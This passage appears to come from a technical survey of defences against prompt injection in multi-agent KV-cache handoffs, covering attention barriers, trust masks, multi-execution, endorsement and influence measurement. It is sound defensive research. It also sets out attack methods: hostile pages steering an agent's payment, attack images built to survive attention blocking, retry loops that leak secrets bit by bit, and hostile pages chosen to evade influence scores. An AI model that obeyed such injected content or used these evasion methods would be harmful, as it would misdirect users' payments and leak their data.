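The denominator also excludes the passage. If the software computed ordinary weights and then set the passage's weights to zero, the other weights would still depend on the passage's keys, because the total used to normalize them included the passage.

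Russinovich's proposition fixes the passage's length and position and has two conditions:

1. No channel carries information from the passage to an outside position, in any layer.
2. The arithmetic is deterministic and batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one request doesn't depend on what else the hardware is processing.

If both hold, replacing the passage with any other text of the same length does not change any bit of the values the model computes at positions outside the passage.

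The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, the hidden state at an outside position is the embedding of its own token, so the passage can't affect it. Suppose the passage has not affected any outside hidden state up to layer $\ell-1$. The model computes each query, key and value in layer $\ell$ from the hidden state at its own position, so those at outside positions are also unaffected. Attention at an outside position combines only these, and the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The outside hidden states after layer $\ell$ are therefore unaffected too, which completes the induction. The second condition ensures that the two runs agree bit for bit, not just in exact arithmetic.

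This is the two-run form of noninterference for passages of equal length. It covers hidden states, so it also covers any token the model generates from them, including sampled tokens if both runs use the same random draws. Trusted text after the passage stays trusted in every layer, whereas with ordinary attention it would become untrusted from the second layer on.

### Length, recurrence, experts and batches

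The guarantee covers only passages of equal length, so the software has to pad them. Russinovich suggests padding to a few standard lengths, but an attacker can still choose among those unless every passage is padded to the same length. The software must also recognise where the passage ends, so Russinovich recommends random delimiters that an attacker can't guess and insert early.

Some newer models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from each position to the next, $s_i = g(s_{i-1}, h_i)$. After the passage, the state depends on what the passage contained, and there is no attention weight to block to remove that influence. The software therefore recomputes the state as if the passage had supplied no input, and positions outside the passage use only the recomputed state.

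Expert routing, where a model sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks (experts), affects the second condition. Software usually groups the tokens that need the same expert and processes them together. A different passage changes the sizes of these groups, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. To prevent this, Russinovich ran every expert for every token in gpt-oss-120B. The model normally uses 4 of its 128 experts per token, so this multiplies the expert computation by 32.

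Even in a model without experts, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it serves more requests at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and they would make an exact comparison of two runs impossible. Batch-invariant software avoids this by always using the same order, but it is usually slower.

Russinovich checked ten models with between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters, half of which had recurrent layers. Each went through four tests on the software that would actually serve it:

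- The tester replaced the passage with other text of the same length, and every number at outside positions had to stay identical.
- The total attention from outside positions to the passage had to be exactly zero.
- For a document without a marked passage, the results had to match those of the unmodified model bit for bit.
- The tester asked about eight facts that appeared only in the passage. The unmodified model knew all eight, and the model with the barrier had to know none.

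All ten models passed all four tests. The proof establishes noninterference for every passage, which a few substitutions can't do, so the tests only have to show that the software meets the proof's conditions.

### A mask for each field

The model can't use a passage that the barrier blocks. If the software blocked the web page at positions 6 to 9, A couldn't find out what the invoice was for. Russinovich acknowledges this and recommends designs like CaMeL for tasks that need the untrusted content. If the software can delete a passage, deletion gives the same protection more easily. The barrier is more useful when a document has to stay complete, or when different requests may use different parts of it. Russinovich proposes several such uses but didn't test any of them in a deployed system.

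The payment's memo must be computed using the page, and its account number must be computed without it. A mask can meet both requirements because the proof works for any set of positions, not only a continuous passage. Let $S$ contain the page, A's notes, B's instructions for the memo, and the memo. These positions may attend to everything before them. B's instructions for the account and the digits of the account number are outside $S$, so they attend only to positions 1 to 5 and to each other.

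The software can also number the account's positions from 6, as if nothing in $S$ existed. The page's length then no longer matters, so the account number also satisfies the purge form of noninterference.

### Why B can't add the mask later

The barrier works only if it was in place when the model computed the cache. Russinovich warns that a shared cache computed while a passage was visible invalidates the guarantee for every later request. If A hands B a cache computed with ordinary attention, B would have to block A's notes at positions 10 to 12 as well as the page at positions 6 to 9, because the page has already influenced the notes.

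Blocking attention to untrusted content late in a conversation can fail if the attacker prepares for it. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested images designed to make a model give a chosen answer later in a conversation, such as a recommendation to buy a particular company's shares. With an earlier type of attack image, blocking attention to the image just before the final question stopped the attack completely. They then designed new images to work despite this block, assuming an attacker with access to the model's weights. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the new images produced the chosen answer about 80 to 90% of the time for two targets and 40 to 60% for two others. They also worked when the model could see the image only during the first turn.

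In a further test, the researchers kept the text of the conversation fixed and swapped the caches. The attack succeeded only with a cache built from the attacker's image, so rebuilding the cache without the image would have stopped it.

Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *LLMON*, propose a markup language whose tags specify which parts of a prompt the serving software should mask. In their test, each prompt contained several instructions, and the model had to carry out one of them. Masking the others raised the scores of three models from 41–43% to 69–72% without retraining. They also expect that excluding untrusted text from the response's attention will guarantee that the text doesn't influence the response. That is true only if the same mask was applied when the model processed the rest of the prompt.

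### A mask and a theorem that point in opposite directions

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes Contextual Integrity Verification, which gives every token a trust level. In the examples, the system prompt has level 100, the user 80 and web content 20. A message authentication code ties each token to its level and position, so an attacker can't raise the level unnoticed. Gupta's theorem is a noninterference property, under which the final hidden state at position $q$ doesn't depend on the token at position $p$ if $p$ has less trust than $q$.

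The mask in the paper, however, permits the flow that the theorem forbids. It allows position $i$ to attend to position $j$ when $T_i \ge T_j$ and blocks it when $T_i < T_j$. Suppose a context has just two positions, a web token with trust 20 followed by a user's token with trust 80. When the model processes the second position, it compares the levels and finds $80 \ge 20$, so the mask lets the user's token read the web token. If both positions match the query equally well, then

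$$o_2 = \tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2$$

When $v_2$ is 2, the result at the trusted position is 1 if the web token has the value 0 and 3 if it has the value 4. The theorem requires these results to be the same. The proof assumes that the weight $a_{21}$ is zero, but the mask as printed makes it one half.

Reversing the inequality repairs the proof. The user's token then reads only itself, so $o_2 = 2$ whichever web token comes first. The printed mask keeps secrets from less trusted positions. If the user's token comes first, for example, the web token can't read it. Gupta lists both kinds of protection as goals. To get both from one ranking, each position would have to attend only to its own level, but then the model could no longer apply the system prompt to a user's request.

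Even with the inequality reversed, the theorem wouldn't cover the model's answer. In Gupta's design, a generated token inherits the lowest trust level among the tokens before it, so anything the model writes after reading a web page has the page's trust level. The theorem protects only positions with a higher trust level than the page. The proof also requires the mask in every layer, but Gupta reports replacing only 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers.

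The test results are impressive but can't settle these problems. None of the 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half without the defence. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1% of the output tokens matched the normal output. The average response took 9.2 seconds, up from 4.4, which Gupta attributes to unoptimised cryptographic code. When Gupta switched off the trust levels in the KV cache, 9.4% of attacks succeeded. With a soft mask that weakened attention without removing it, 1.2% succeeded.

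### Source marks that a model learns to use

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also give the model a mark for the source of every token, but let training determine how strongly it responds. Their "provenance-aware transformer" has four marks, called rings: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own words, 2 for the user and 3 for untrusted data. The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's embedding. It also adds a learned number $B$ to the attention score, which depends on the rings $r_i$ and $r_j$ of the two positions:

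$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,\,r_j}$$

Before training on injection attacks, the researchers set $B$ to a large negative number, $-\delta$, wherever the model's own words or the user's text would attend to untrusted data, and to zero everywhere else.

The penalty worked well in tests. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, between 17% and 24% succeeded against ordinary Llama-3-8B and at most 0.03% against the modified version. Two methods that use the model's own weights to search for effective attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against the ordinary model and about 1.5% against the modified one. Setting $B$ to zero in the finished model raised success rates to between 68% and 90%, so the defence depends heavily on the penalty. In a comparison of general answers, the modified model did about as well as the original.

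The result is still a strong tendency rather than noninterference. A penalty of $-\delta$ multiplies an untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by $e^{-\delta}$, which is about 1/22,000 for $\delta = 10$. This factor is never zero, and an untrusted key can cancel it by matching the query well enough to raise its attention score by $\delta$. Russinovich's barrier sets the weight to zero whatever the key.

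The design also fits cache handoffs poorly. Zhang and colleagues put no initial penalty on attention from the system prompt to untrusted data, because they assume the system prompt comes first. In the payment example, B's instructions come from the operator but start at position 13, after the page, so they could attend to the page without that penalty. The account number could then attend to them. A's notes would also count as the model's own words, although A wrote them after reading the page. *Heads of Security* (2026), which trains attention gates that depend on each token's trust, typically counts the model's own output as trusted too.

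*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that no training can fully separate commands from data if the model has only the words to distinguish them, and that some data will always have a nonzero chance of being treated as a command. This is a weak claim, since a model that samples its output gives every token a positive probability anyway. The argument better supports having trusted software assign the marks, as Zhang and colleagues do, though reliable marks don't guarantee that a trained model will use them correctly.

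### One run for each level of trust

The alternative to controlling attention is to keep untrusted text out of the run that produces the protected output. In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running a program once for each security level. They wrote the rules for secrets. For two levels of trust, the rules become:

- The trusted run gets the trusted inputs and a fixed default value in place of each untrusted one.
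- The untrusted run gets all inputs.
- Each output comes only from the run at its own level, and the software discards the other run's version.

*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) puts the idea into one line. Write $\pi$ for the program, $x{\downarrow}\ell$ for the part of the input that level $\ell$ may use, and $@\ell$ for keeping only the outputs at that level:

$$\mathrm{ME}[\pi](x) = \bigcup_{\ell} \pi(x{\downarrow}\ell)\,@\,\ell$$

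Noninterference holds because the run that produces a trusted output never receives untrusted input. This argument doesn't require analysing the program, so it applies to a language model as well as to a short script.

Requesting some inputs has side effects. For example, if both runs asked the user to confirm the payment, the user would see the question twice. The untrusted run therefore waits for the trusted run to ask and reuses the answer. The trusted run must never wait for the untrusted run, because the page could then influence the trusted run's timing.

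Devriese and Piessens also proved that the method doesn't change the behaviour of a program that is already noninterfering, as long as the program finishes. A language model is rarely noninterfering in the strict sense, because reading a page normally shifts its probabilities at least slightly. Under the method, its trusted output may therefore differ from that of an ordinary run, even when the page is harmless.

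In their tests of JavaScript programs with two levels, running one copy after the other at least doubled the time for most programs. Running both at once on a two-core processor added 2 to 25% to the time and 50 to 100% to the memory. One program that spent most of its time waiting for input and output finished sooner, because its two copies could wait at the same time.

Algehed and Flanagan (2021) explain in *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* that with more levels, the number of runs can grow exponentially. If labels are sets of writers, ten writers give 1,024 possible labels. Algehed and Flanagan reduce the overhead by using a simpler system of labels. An agent also needs runs only for the labels that its outputs use, and the payment form has two labels.

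### Two branches for one payment form

Full multi-execution would run both agents twice from the beginning. In the payment example, the two runs would do identical work up to position 5, so the software can do that part once and then branch. A computes positions 1 to 5, and the software saves a copy of the cache. A then reads the page and writes its notes. B fills in the form in two separate runs:

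| | Account | Memo |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from A | 1–5 | 1–12 |
| First position of B's instructions | 6 | 13 |
| Sources that could influence the field | Operator, requester | Operator, requester, page's author |
| Label of the field | T | U |

Write $C_{1..5}$ for the first five positions of A's cache, $b$ for B's instructions about the account, and $r$ for the random draws in that run. The account number is then

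$$\text{account} = f(C_{1..5},\, b,\, r)$$

The page does not appear on the right-hand side. $C_{1..5}$ doesn't depend on it because attention is causal, and $b$ doesn't because the operator wrote it. The account number is the same whatever the page contains, and even if there is no page, so it satisfies both the two-run form and the purge form.

FIDES does something similar for text by hiding the page in a variable. Here, B reads the page directly when writing the memo, but it does so in a run that can't affect the account.

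The software around the two runs has to preserve the separation:

- Ordinary code must put the two fields into the form. If a model that had read the page copied the account number into it, the number would become untrusted again.
- Each run needs its own random numbers. With a shared sequence, a longer memo could use up draws and change those left for the account.
- The page must not decide whether the payment happens. If a hostile page makes the memo run hang, the software could submit the form with a blank memo after a fixed time.

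With ordinary attention, the software can also wait until A has finished and then crop the cache to five positions, which gives the same result. Cropping doesn't work for models with recurrent layers, because their state after position 12 has no separate part for position 5. For these models, the software has to save a copy before A opens the page. The same applies to a sliding-window cache that has already overwritten its early entries.

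Serving software increasingly supports such copies, mainly for speed. *Execution-State Capsules* (2026) describes a system that can save a model's complete state, restore it, go back to an earlier state, or continue from one state in several sessions. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes branches that share the cache entries for their common beginning. The software allocates new memory only when a branch continues with its own text. In the payment example, the account run would therefore need almost no extra memory.

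### Rebuilding the clean part from text

If nobody saved a copy in time, B can rebuild positions 1 to 5 from the system prompt and the request. It should get both texts directly from the operator and the user rather than through A, so that even a compromised A can't influence the account number.

Rebuilding a cache can reproduce the saved one exactly. In *Recompute or Restore?* (2026), rebuilt entries were bit-for-bit identical to entries moved to ordinary memory and back. That comparison used the same input and the same compiled version of the model, but different software or hardware may round differently. Rebuilding also stopped every attack in the rollback experiments of *Aborted but Not Forgotten*.

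### A's notes, read again as text

B may need A's notes as well as the request, for example because they contain a plan for the payment. One option is to give B the text of the notes and have it compute new cache entries without access to the page or A's old entries. This removes the leftover state, because the new entries depend only on the text and B's own trusted context.

But A chose the words after reading the page. Write $w(p)$ for the notes that A writes after page $p$, and $x$ for the trusted text. B's account number is then

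$$\text{account} = f\big(x,\, w(p)\big)$$

After the rebuild, if two pages lead A to write the same three words, B computes the same account number for both. With A's original cache entries, B might have computed different numbers. But if a page leads A to write a different account number in its notes, B will still read that number after the rebuild. The notes must therefore keep the label U, and the account run must leave them out.

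If the notes have to be trusted, A can write a second set without access to the page. This is multi-execution applied to A, whose input would be the system prompt, the request and a blank page of fixed length in place of the real one. A could plan the payment in those notes but couldn't describe the invoice.

### How much of the speed remains

Separation requires extra computation, which cache handoffs were meant to avoid. Rossi and colleagues tested handoffs between agents that combine information from long documents. Their method was 1.3 to 8.0 times as fast as text messages on one benchmark and 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast on another. It was also more accurate, by 7 to 21 percentage points on the first and 9 to 15 on the second. A system that rebuilt every cache from text would lose some of that speed.

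Splitting the payment form into two runs loses very little efficiency. The memo run receives A's full cache and keeps all the benefit of the handoff, while the account run reuses positions 1 to 5. B still generates each field only once, so the main extra work is reading instructions for two runs. At the reading speed that *Aborted but Not Forgotten* measured on one server, 500 extra tokens of instructions take about 23 milliseconds. The two runs can also be done in parallel.

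Rebuilding is often fast too, because a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text. In the breakdown by Fu and colleagues, writing the message took up most of the time in a text exchange. Rebuilding positions 1 to 5 requires no new text, since the system prompt and the request already exist as text.

Rereading a long document, though, takes far more computation than reusing its cache. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) measured a 49.7-fold difference for a document of 3,774 tokens. Liu's survey reports that an agent on a small device may need about 15.7 seconds to reread 4,000 tokens. But *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* also found that the network charges for delivering a cache exceeded the cost of the reading it saved, so agents at different companies might do better to rebuild the cache anyway.

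Having B reread A's notes loses more of the advantage of handing over the cache. Liu describes RelayCaching, which takes the entries A computed while writing and reuses more than 80% of them in B's prompt, so that B's first word appears up to 4.7 times sooner. But those entries can carry the page's influence beyond the words, so removing this leftover state means giving up the faster start. If A worked in latent steps, it has no words to pass on and would first have to write some, which is the slow part of a text exchange.

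For many tasks, the lost information matters more than the lost time. If the requester has a euro account and a dollar account, the account run can't use the page to choose between them, and with fixed random draws it picks the same one every time. If that is the euro account, the field is always clean but is wrong for every dollar invoice. Devriese and Piessens describe the same effect in ordinary programs, where a program that depends on forbidden input still runs but receives default data instead.

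## Allowing a limited amount of influence

To pay a dollar invoice from the dollar account, the account run needs the currency from the supplier's page. Software can deliberately pass on that one fact, but it has to keep the rest of the page from reaching the run.

### Endorsing a single word

Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. In the payment example, B could read A's full cache in a separate run and answer only "euros" or "dollars". Ordinary code would then check that the answer is one of those two words, change its label from U to T, and add it to the account run, which otherwise uses only positions 1 to 5.

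The code has to pass on only the word, not the cache entries that B computed for it, because those entries can carry information from the page beyond the currency. The account run computes fresh entries for the word.

Someone must also decide what deserves endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer could justify a more lenient label, but warns that a signature shouldn't confer trust automatically. For example, an operator might accept a currency only from pages that the supplier has signed.

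LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, has an explicit `endorse` operation. In their example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can serve as the subject of a reply. A label in LLMbda has an integrity part $i$ (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality part $s$ (public or secret). Endorsement takes the integrity part from a target label that the programmer supplies and the confidentiality part from the value:

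$$\text{new label} = pc \sqcup (i_{\text{target}},\, s_{\text{value}})$$

The program-counter label $pc$ stays in the formula, so a program that runs `endorse` because of an untrusted condition still gets an untrusted result.

Suppose the quarantined conversation also contained the requester's bank balance, which is secret. Its answer would then be both untrusted and secret. Endorsement makes the answer trusted but leaves it secret, so it may influence the payment, but the program still can't email it to the supplier.

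Garby and colleagues prove that this separation holds for every program in the language. Their "insulated" guarantee is TIPNI for an observer who ignores the integrity part of every label. Secrets stay out of public outputs whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses, although they can still influence whether the program terminates, which TIPNI always allows. The theorem doesn't protect the integrity of anything that depends on the endorsed value. Its protection depends on how the designer divides the labels, and it protects nothing if every distinction counts as integrity.

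### Robust declassification

Declassification is the matching exception for secrets, a deliberate decision to make secret data public. Suppose that, as a check, the agent may tell the supplier the last four digits of the requester's account number. If the web page could change which four digits the agent discloses, an attacker could collect all of the digits in a few rounds.

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to exclude this. Write $r(s,a)$ for what the attacker sees when the secret is $s$ and the attacker has written $a$. The release is robust if, for all secrets $s, s'$ and all texts $a, a'$,

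$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s,a') = r(s',a')$$

Under the intended rule, the attacker cannot distinguish two account numbers with the same last four digits, and this must remain true whatever the attacker writes.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues get a form of this by requiring every consequential call to have the label T. Only a trusted context can then trigger a release, even without a separate rule for secrets, so they presume that any release is intentional. Endorsement can weaken that presumption, because the page can again influence the release if the endorsed currency determines whose digits the agent discloses. Garby and colleagues describe an optional restriction that stops endorsed code from generating code with its own `endorse` operations, so that one exception can't create others.

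### Influence counted in bits

In 2009, James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song proposed measuring an attacker's influence as channel capacity. For a program without randomness, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outputs that the attacker can bring about. With $f(x,p)$ for the output given trusted text $x$ and page $p$,

$$\text{capacity}(x) = \log_2 \big|\{\, f(x,p) : p \text{ is any page} \,\}\big|$$

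Noninterference allows zero bits of influence, so every page leads to the same output. Newsome and colleagues measured influence in bits to identify false alarms in taint tracking. A server may legitimately let a request choose among a few jump addresses, but an attacker who has hijacked the program can often choose almost any address.

| What the attacker chooses | Alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|
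| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| An eight-digit account number | $10^8$ | 26.6 |
| A page of four tokens | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | 69 |
| Every bit of a 279 MB cache | $2^{2.2 \text{ billion}}$ | 2.2 billion |

The last row uses the size of the caches in Brito and Baquero's experiments ($279 \times 10^6$ bytes × 8). This figure is an upper bound because it counts every pattern that the memory could hold. An honest agent computes its cache from text, so it can't produce more different caches than there are texts. In the payment example, the cache takes up about 14 million bits. But if the trusted text is fixed, an attacker who writes four tokens can choose among at most $5 \times 10^{20}$ versions of the cache, which is 69 bits. Only an attacker who can overwrite the cache's numbers directly can approach the upper bound, and even then many different patterns would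 lead B to the same answer.

Influence has to pass through every stage, so the stage that can carry the least information sets the limit. If B may answer only "euros" or "dollars", the page has at most one bit of influence on the answer, however large the cache is. This also holds when B samples its answer, because a choice between two words can't convey more than one bit.

FIDES includes such limits in its labels. Each label has a security part and a type, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A quarantined model answers a question about hidden data, and constrained decoding (blocking every token that would break the required format) keeps the answer within its type. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no for a consequential action but refuse untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left constrained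 decoding out of the version they ran on AgentDojo because few of the tasks needed it, so those results don't test this exception.

### Repeated small leaks

If each answer offers $k$ choices and the agent asks $n$ times, the attacker may get up to $n\log_2 k$ bits. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers can specify an eight-digit account number.

The labels in FIDES don't track how much influence several answers have in total. Joining two equal labels gives the same label, so ten untrusted yes-or-no answers together still have the type of a single yes or no. To limit the total, software would need a separate budget that it reduces with each answer. The same budget would have to apply across several payments, since an attacker can edit the page between invoices.

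CaMeL's retry loop can unintentionally turn a small allowed leak into a larger one. The loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, and asks for a new plan when one fails. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the model may have seen an error message from the previous one. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, such as whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. TIPNI would also allow one such bit per run, but Garby and colleagues point out that the loop allows any number of runs. A driver that picks each threshold based on the previous outcome can halve the range of possible balances each time, so 20 attempts can identify any whole-number balance up to about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the leak, but offers no formal guarantee that this works.

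Capping the number of attempts would help. A loop that tries at most three times and stops at the first success has only four possible histories, so the pattern of successes and failures reveals at most two bits.

### When one bit is enough

Capacity depends on the number of alternatives, regardless of their consequences. A page that determines which of eight wordings the agent uses for the memo has three bits of influence but can do little harm. It could do more harm with just one bit if that bit determined whether the agent pays at all.

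The contents of the list matter more than its length. If the two options are the requester's euro account and the requester's dollar account, the worst an attacker can do is cause a payment in the wrong currency. If the options are "the account in the request" and "the account on the page", the attacker still controls only one bit but can receive the money.

Costa and colleagues use a similar exception for their calendar task. A quarantined model answers yes or no to whether any email proposes a meeting, and the planner acts on the answer. They argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, which is reasonable because it has no room for an instruction. But after a yes, a second query takes the date, time and participants from the same emails, so an attacker whose email produces the yes can also supply the details of the entry. That is probably acceptable for a calendar but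 would not be for a payment.

A designer who endorses a choice from a list should be willing to accept any option on it, even if an attacker picked it. RANDORI's two failures happened in a task with no such list, where a file determined the payment.

### Siddiqui's method: write the answer again

Some tasks have no short list of answers. Several research groups have therefore looked for inputs that made no difference to a particular answer, so that the software can drop their labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

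1. The model writes an answer $y$ using the full context $C$.
2. The software looks for a more permissive label $L'$ such that $y$ remains almost as likely when the model reads only $C_{L'}$, the documents whose labels may flow to $L'$.
3. The model writes a new answer $y'$ from $C_{L'}$ alone.
4. The software returns $y'$ with the label $L'$ and discards $y$.

The search measures likelihood by perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean):

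$$\mathrm{PP}(y \mid C) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[y_i \mid C, y_{<i}]\Big)^{-1/n}$$

The software accepts a label if perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance $\lambda$. If every digit of an account number has probability 0.98 with the page and 0.95 without it, perplexity rises from 1.02 to 1.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 would let the software drop the page.

In one test, each question came with 14 documents of personal data, and several different subsets could support the answer. The search found exactly the right subsets, out of about 16,000 possible ones, for 85.9% of the questions. When asked directly which documents it had used, a small model was right for 1.6% of the questions and a large one for 12.7%. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that, in conversations with an agent that searched the web, emails and calendars, the label was more permissive than the baseline's in more than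 85% of cases.

News articles were harder. With Llama-2-7B and a search engine that always found the right articles, the method improved 56.7% of the labels that it could have improved. In 22.7% of the cases where it assigned a better label, it had dropped an article that the correct answer required. The label on $y'$ is still accurate in those cases, because the model wrote $y'$ without that article, but the answer may be worse.

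### RTBAS: screen first, then write

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), before the agent produces its final message, a screener marks the passages of the conversation that the next step seems to need. The software joins the labels of those passages and blanks out every passage whose label is not allowed to flow to the joined label. The model then writes its tool call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the system asks the user to confirm.

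The blanking works by label, so if the next step needs one untrusted email, the joined label becomes U and all the other untrusted passages stay visible too, including any hostile ones.

The screener comes in two versions. In one, a second language model judges which passages matter. In the other, the agent drafts a message, a small open model computes how strongly the draft depends on each passage, and a trained classifier decides. The dependence score for an input token $i$ and an output token $o$ multiplies each attention weight $A$ by the effect that changing it would have on the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, and adds up the results over all heads and layers:

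$$\text{score}_{i,o} \approx \sum_{\text{heads, layers}} \left| A_{i,o}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{i,o}} \right|$$

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, the share of completed tasks fell by less than 1% with the judging model and by 3% with the attention scores. Without an attack, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The agent did much worse in the Slack setting, completing 22% of tasks with the judging model and 33% with the attention scores, because many of those tasks involve acting on web page content. RTBAS refused doubtful calls in these tests instead of asking a user, which lowered completion. Banking tasks took about twice as long as they did without a defence.

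### What small attention weights leave out

The attention scores contain information about which passages a tool call depends on, but no threshold separates those passages from irrelevant ones. In conversations recorded with Claude, 44% of the passages that a tool call depended on scored below 0.2, as did most of the irrelevant ones. The classifier was right 81% of the time on new data. Zhong and colleagues note that the method may miss subtler dependencies.

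Even within a single layer, a small attention weight doesn't imply a small effect. Suppose a position gives weight 0.99 to a trusted entry with value 0.5 and weight 0.01 to an entry from the page with value $v$. The result is $0.495 + 0.01v$. If the attacker can move $v$ between −50 and 50, the result ranges from about 0 to 1. The score in RTBAS partly corrects for this by including the effect on the loss, but only for the page the agent actually read.

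Scores based on attention from the answer to the page also miss influence that arrives through other positions. In Li's experiments, replacing a field's own cache entries barely changed the model's decision, because entries later in the text had already stored it. So B could give positions 6 to 9 almost no attention and still follow the page through A's notes.

### An attacker who works against the measurement

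Štorek and colleagues measure influence more carefully in GIF. They ask how much the probabilities of the next token move when small random changes disturb the embeddings of a passage. Let $J$ describe how the final hidden state responds to such changes, $W$ how the scores of the possible tokens respond to the hidden state, and $F$ how the probabilities respond to those scores. The influence of a passage, for disturbances of size $\tau$, is

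$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau M), \qquad M = J^{\top}W^{\top}F\,W J$$

In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a high salary. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the rest. These figures aren't comparable with the one bit in a yes-or-no answer, because they depend on $\tau$. Quadrupling $\tau$ adds about one bit for each direction to which the output is already sensitive.

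GIF missed very few attacks on three benchmarks and consistently outperformed attention-based methods, including that of RTBAS. Scores from small models also transferred to models up to 200 times as large. Štorek and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked proof, that as the disturbances shrink, GIF underestimates the information that gets through by at most an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$.

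But the proof covers only small changes around one fixed prompt, and an attacker can replace the whole page. Suppose the probability of a wrong account is $1/(1+e^{10-s})$, where $s$ depends on the page. The probability is about 0.00005 for a harmless page with $s = 0$ and 0.99995 for a hostile page with $s = 20$. Small changes to either page hardly affect the probability, so both would get a score near zero, even though only the hostile page changes the account. The successful attacks in the tests were evidently more sensitive to small changes, or GIF would have missed them, but the proof doesn't prevent an attacker from looking for a hostile page with low sensitivity.

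That worry has a precedent in Brito and Baquero's filter for harmful caches, which stopped working once the attacker took it into account. Tests that remove an input, such as their removal of one specialist at a time, have a related limit. A specialist whose removal changed nothing might still change the answer if it sent something else.

### Scoring leaves the page in the computation

Measuring influence matters much less for security if the software writes the answer again afterwards. Suppose the requester has two eight-digit account numbers that differ in the first digit. Without the page, B picks each with probability 0.5. With a hostile page, B picks the second account with probability 1. Removing the page then raises the perplexity of the answer from 1 to $0.5^{-1/8} \approx 1.09$, because perplexity averages over all eight digits and only the first is uncertain. With a tolerance of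 0.1, the search would classify the page as having no real influence, even though the page determined which account B chose.

If the software kept that answer and merely changed its label to T, the attacker would have succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues discard it and have B write a new one without the page, which is again a fair draw between the two accounts. A mistake in the search can therefore spoil the answer, but it can't carry the page's text into it. RTBAS has the same protection, as its inventors point out, because the model writes its tool call after the software has blanked out the page. (In the printed algorithm, the step that replies to the user receives the full conversation. That is presumably a slip, since the definitions require the blanked version there too.)

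GIF instead leaves the page in the context and uses the scores to decide which passages a further check should examine. A missed influence then remains in the answer.

Siddiqui and colleagues treat the context as a set of separate documents, and the model reads the chosen ones afresh. To write the answer again after a cache handoff, B has to go back to the entries from before the page, at positions 1 to 5, and recompute anything else it needs from trusted text, because deleting the page's own entries isn't enough.

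### The page's say in what to drop

Both methods look at the page when they decide whether to drop it, so the decision itself depends on untrusted text. With only the labels T and U, the damage is limited. Let $q(p)$ be the probability that the software drops page $p$, and $\mu(a)$ the probability that B chooses account $a$ when it writes the answer without the page. If the payment form accepts only T, and the two steps use separate random draws, then

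$$\Pr[\text{pay } a \mid x, p] = q(p)\,\mu(a) \;\le\; \mu(a)$$

The same bound $\mu$ applies to every page, so the outcomes are compatible in the sense of Garby and colleagues, and the system satisfies TIPNI. The page can affect whether a payment happens but not which account receives it. If a blocked payment goes to the user for confirmation, as in RTBAS, the page can also affect which account receives it, because it may have influenced what the user sees.

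With more labels, the page can also affect the account. Suppose the request names one account, a colleague's message names another, and the form accepts data from the requester alone or from both people. The page's wording could affect whether the search classifies the colleague's message as necessary, and so determine which account B uses, even though B writes the answer without the page and from sources the form accepts. With $k$ acceptable labels, this choice can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits.

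The software can avoid the problem by fixing the label in advance. If the form is known to accept only T, the software can run B on the trusted text immediately, without a search, as the separate account run does. Screening is useful mainly when nobody knows beforehand where an answer will go.

### LCGuard protects secrets

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, limit what gets through a cache handoff by changing the cache itself. Before agent A sends its keys and values, a trained transformation alters them. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct A's private inputs from the altered cache, while the transformation learns to make this hard and still let the team do its task. With $\phi$ for the settings of the transformation, $\psi$ for those of the decoder, and $\beta$ for the importance of secrecy, the aim is

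$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

(The printed formula has a plus sign, which contradicts the description around it.)

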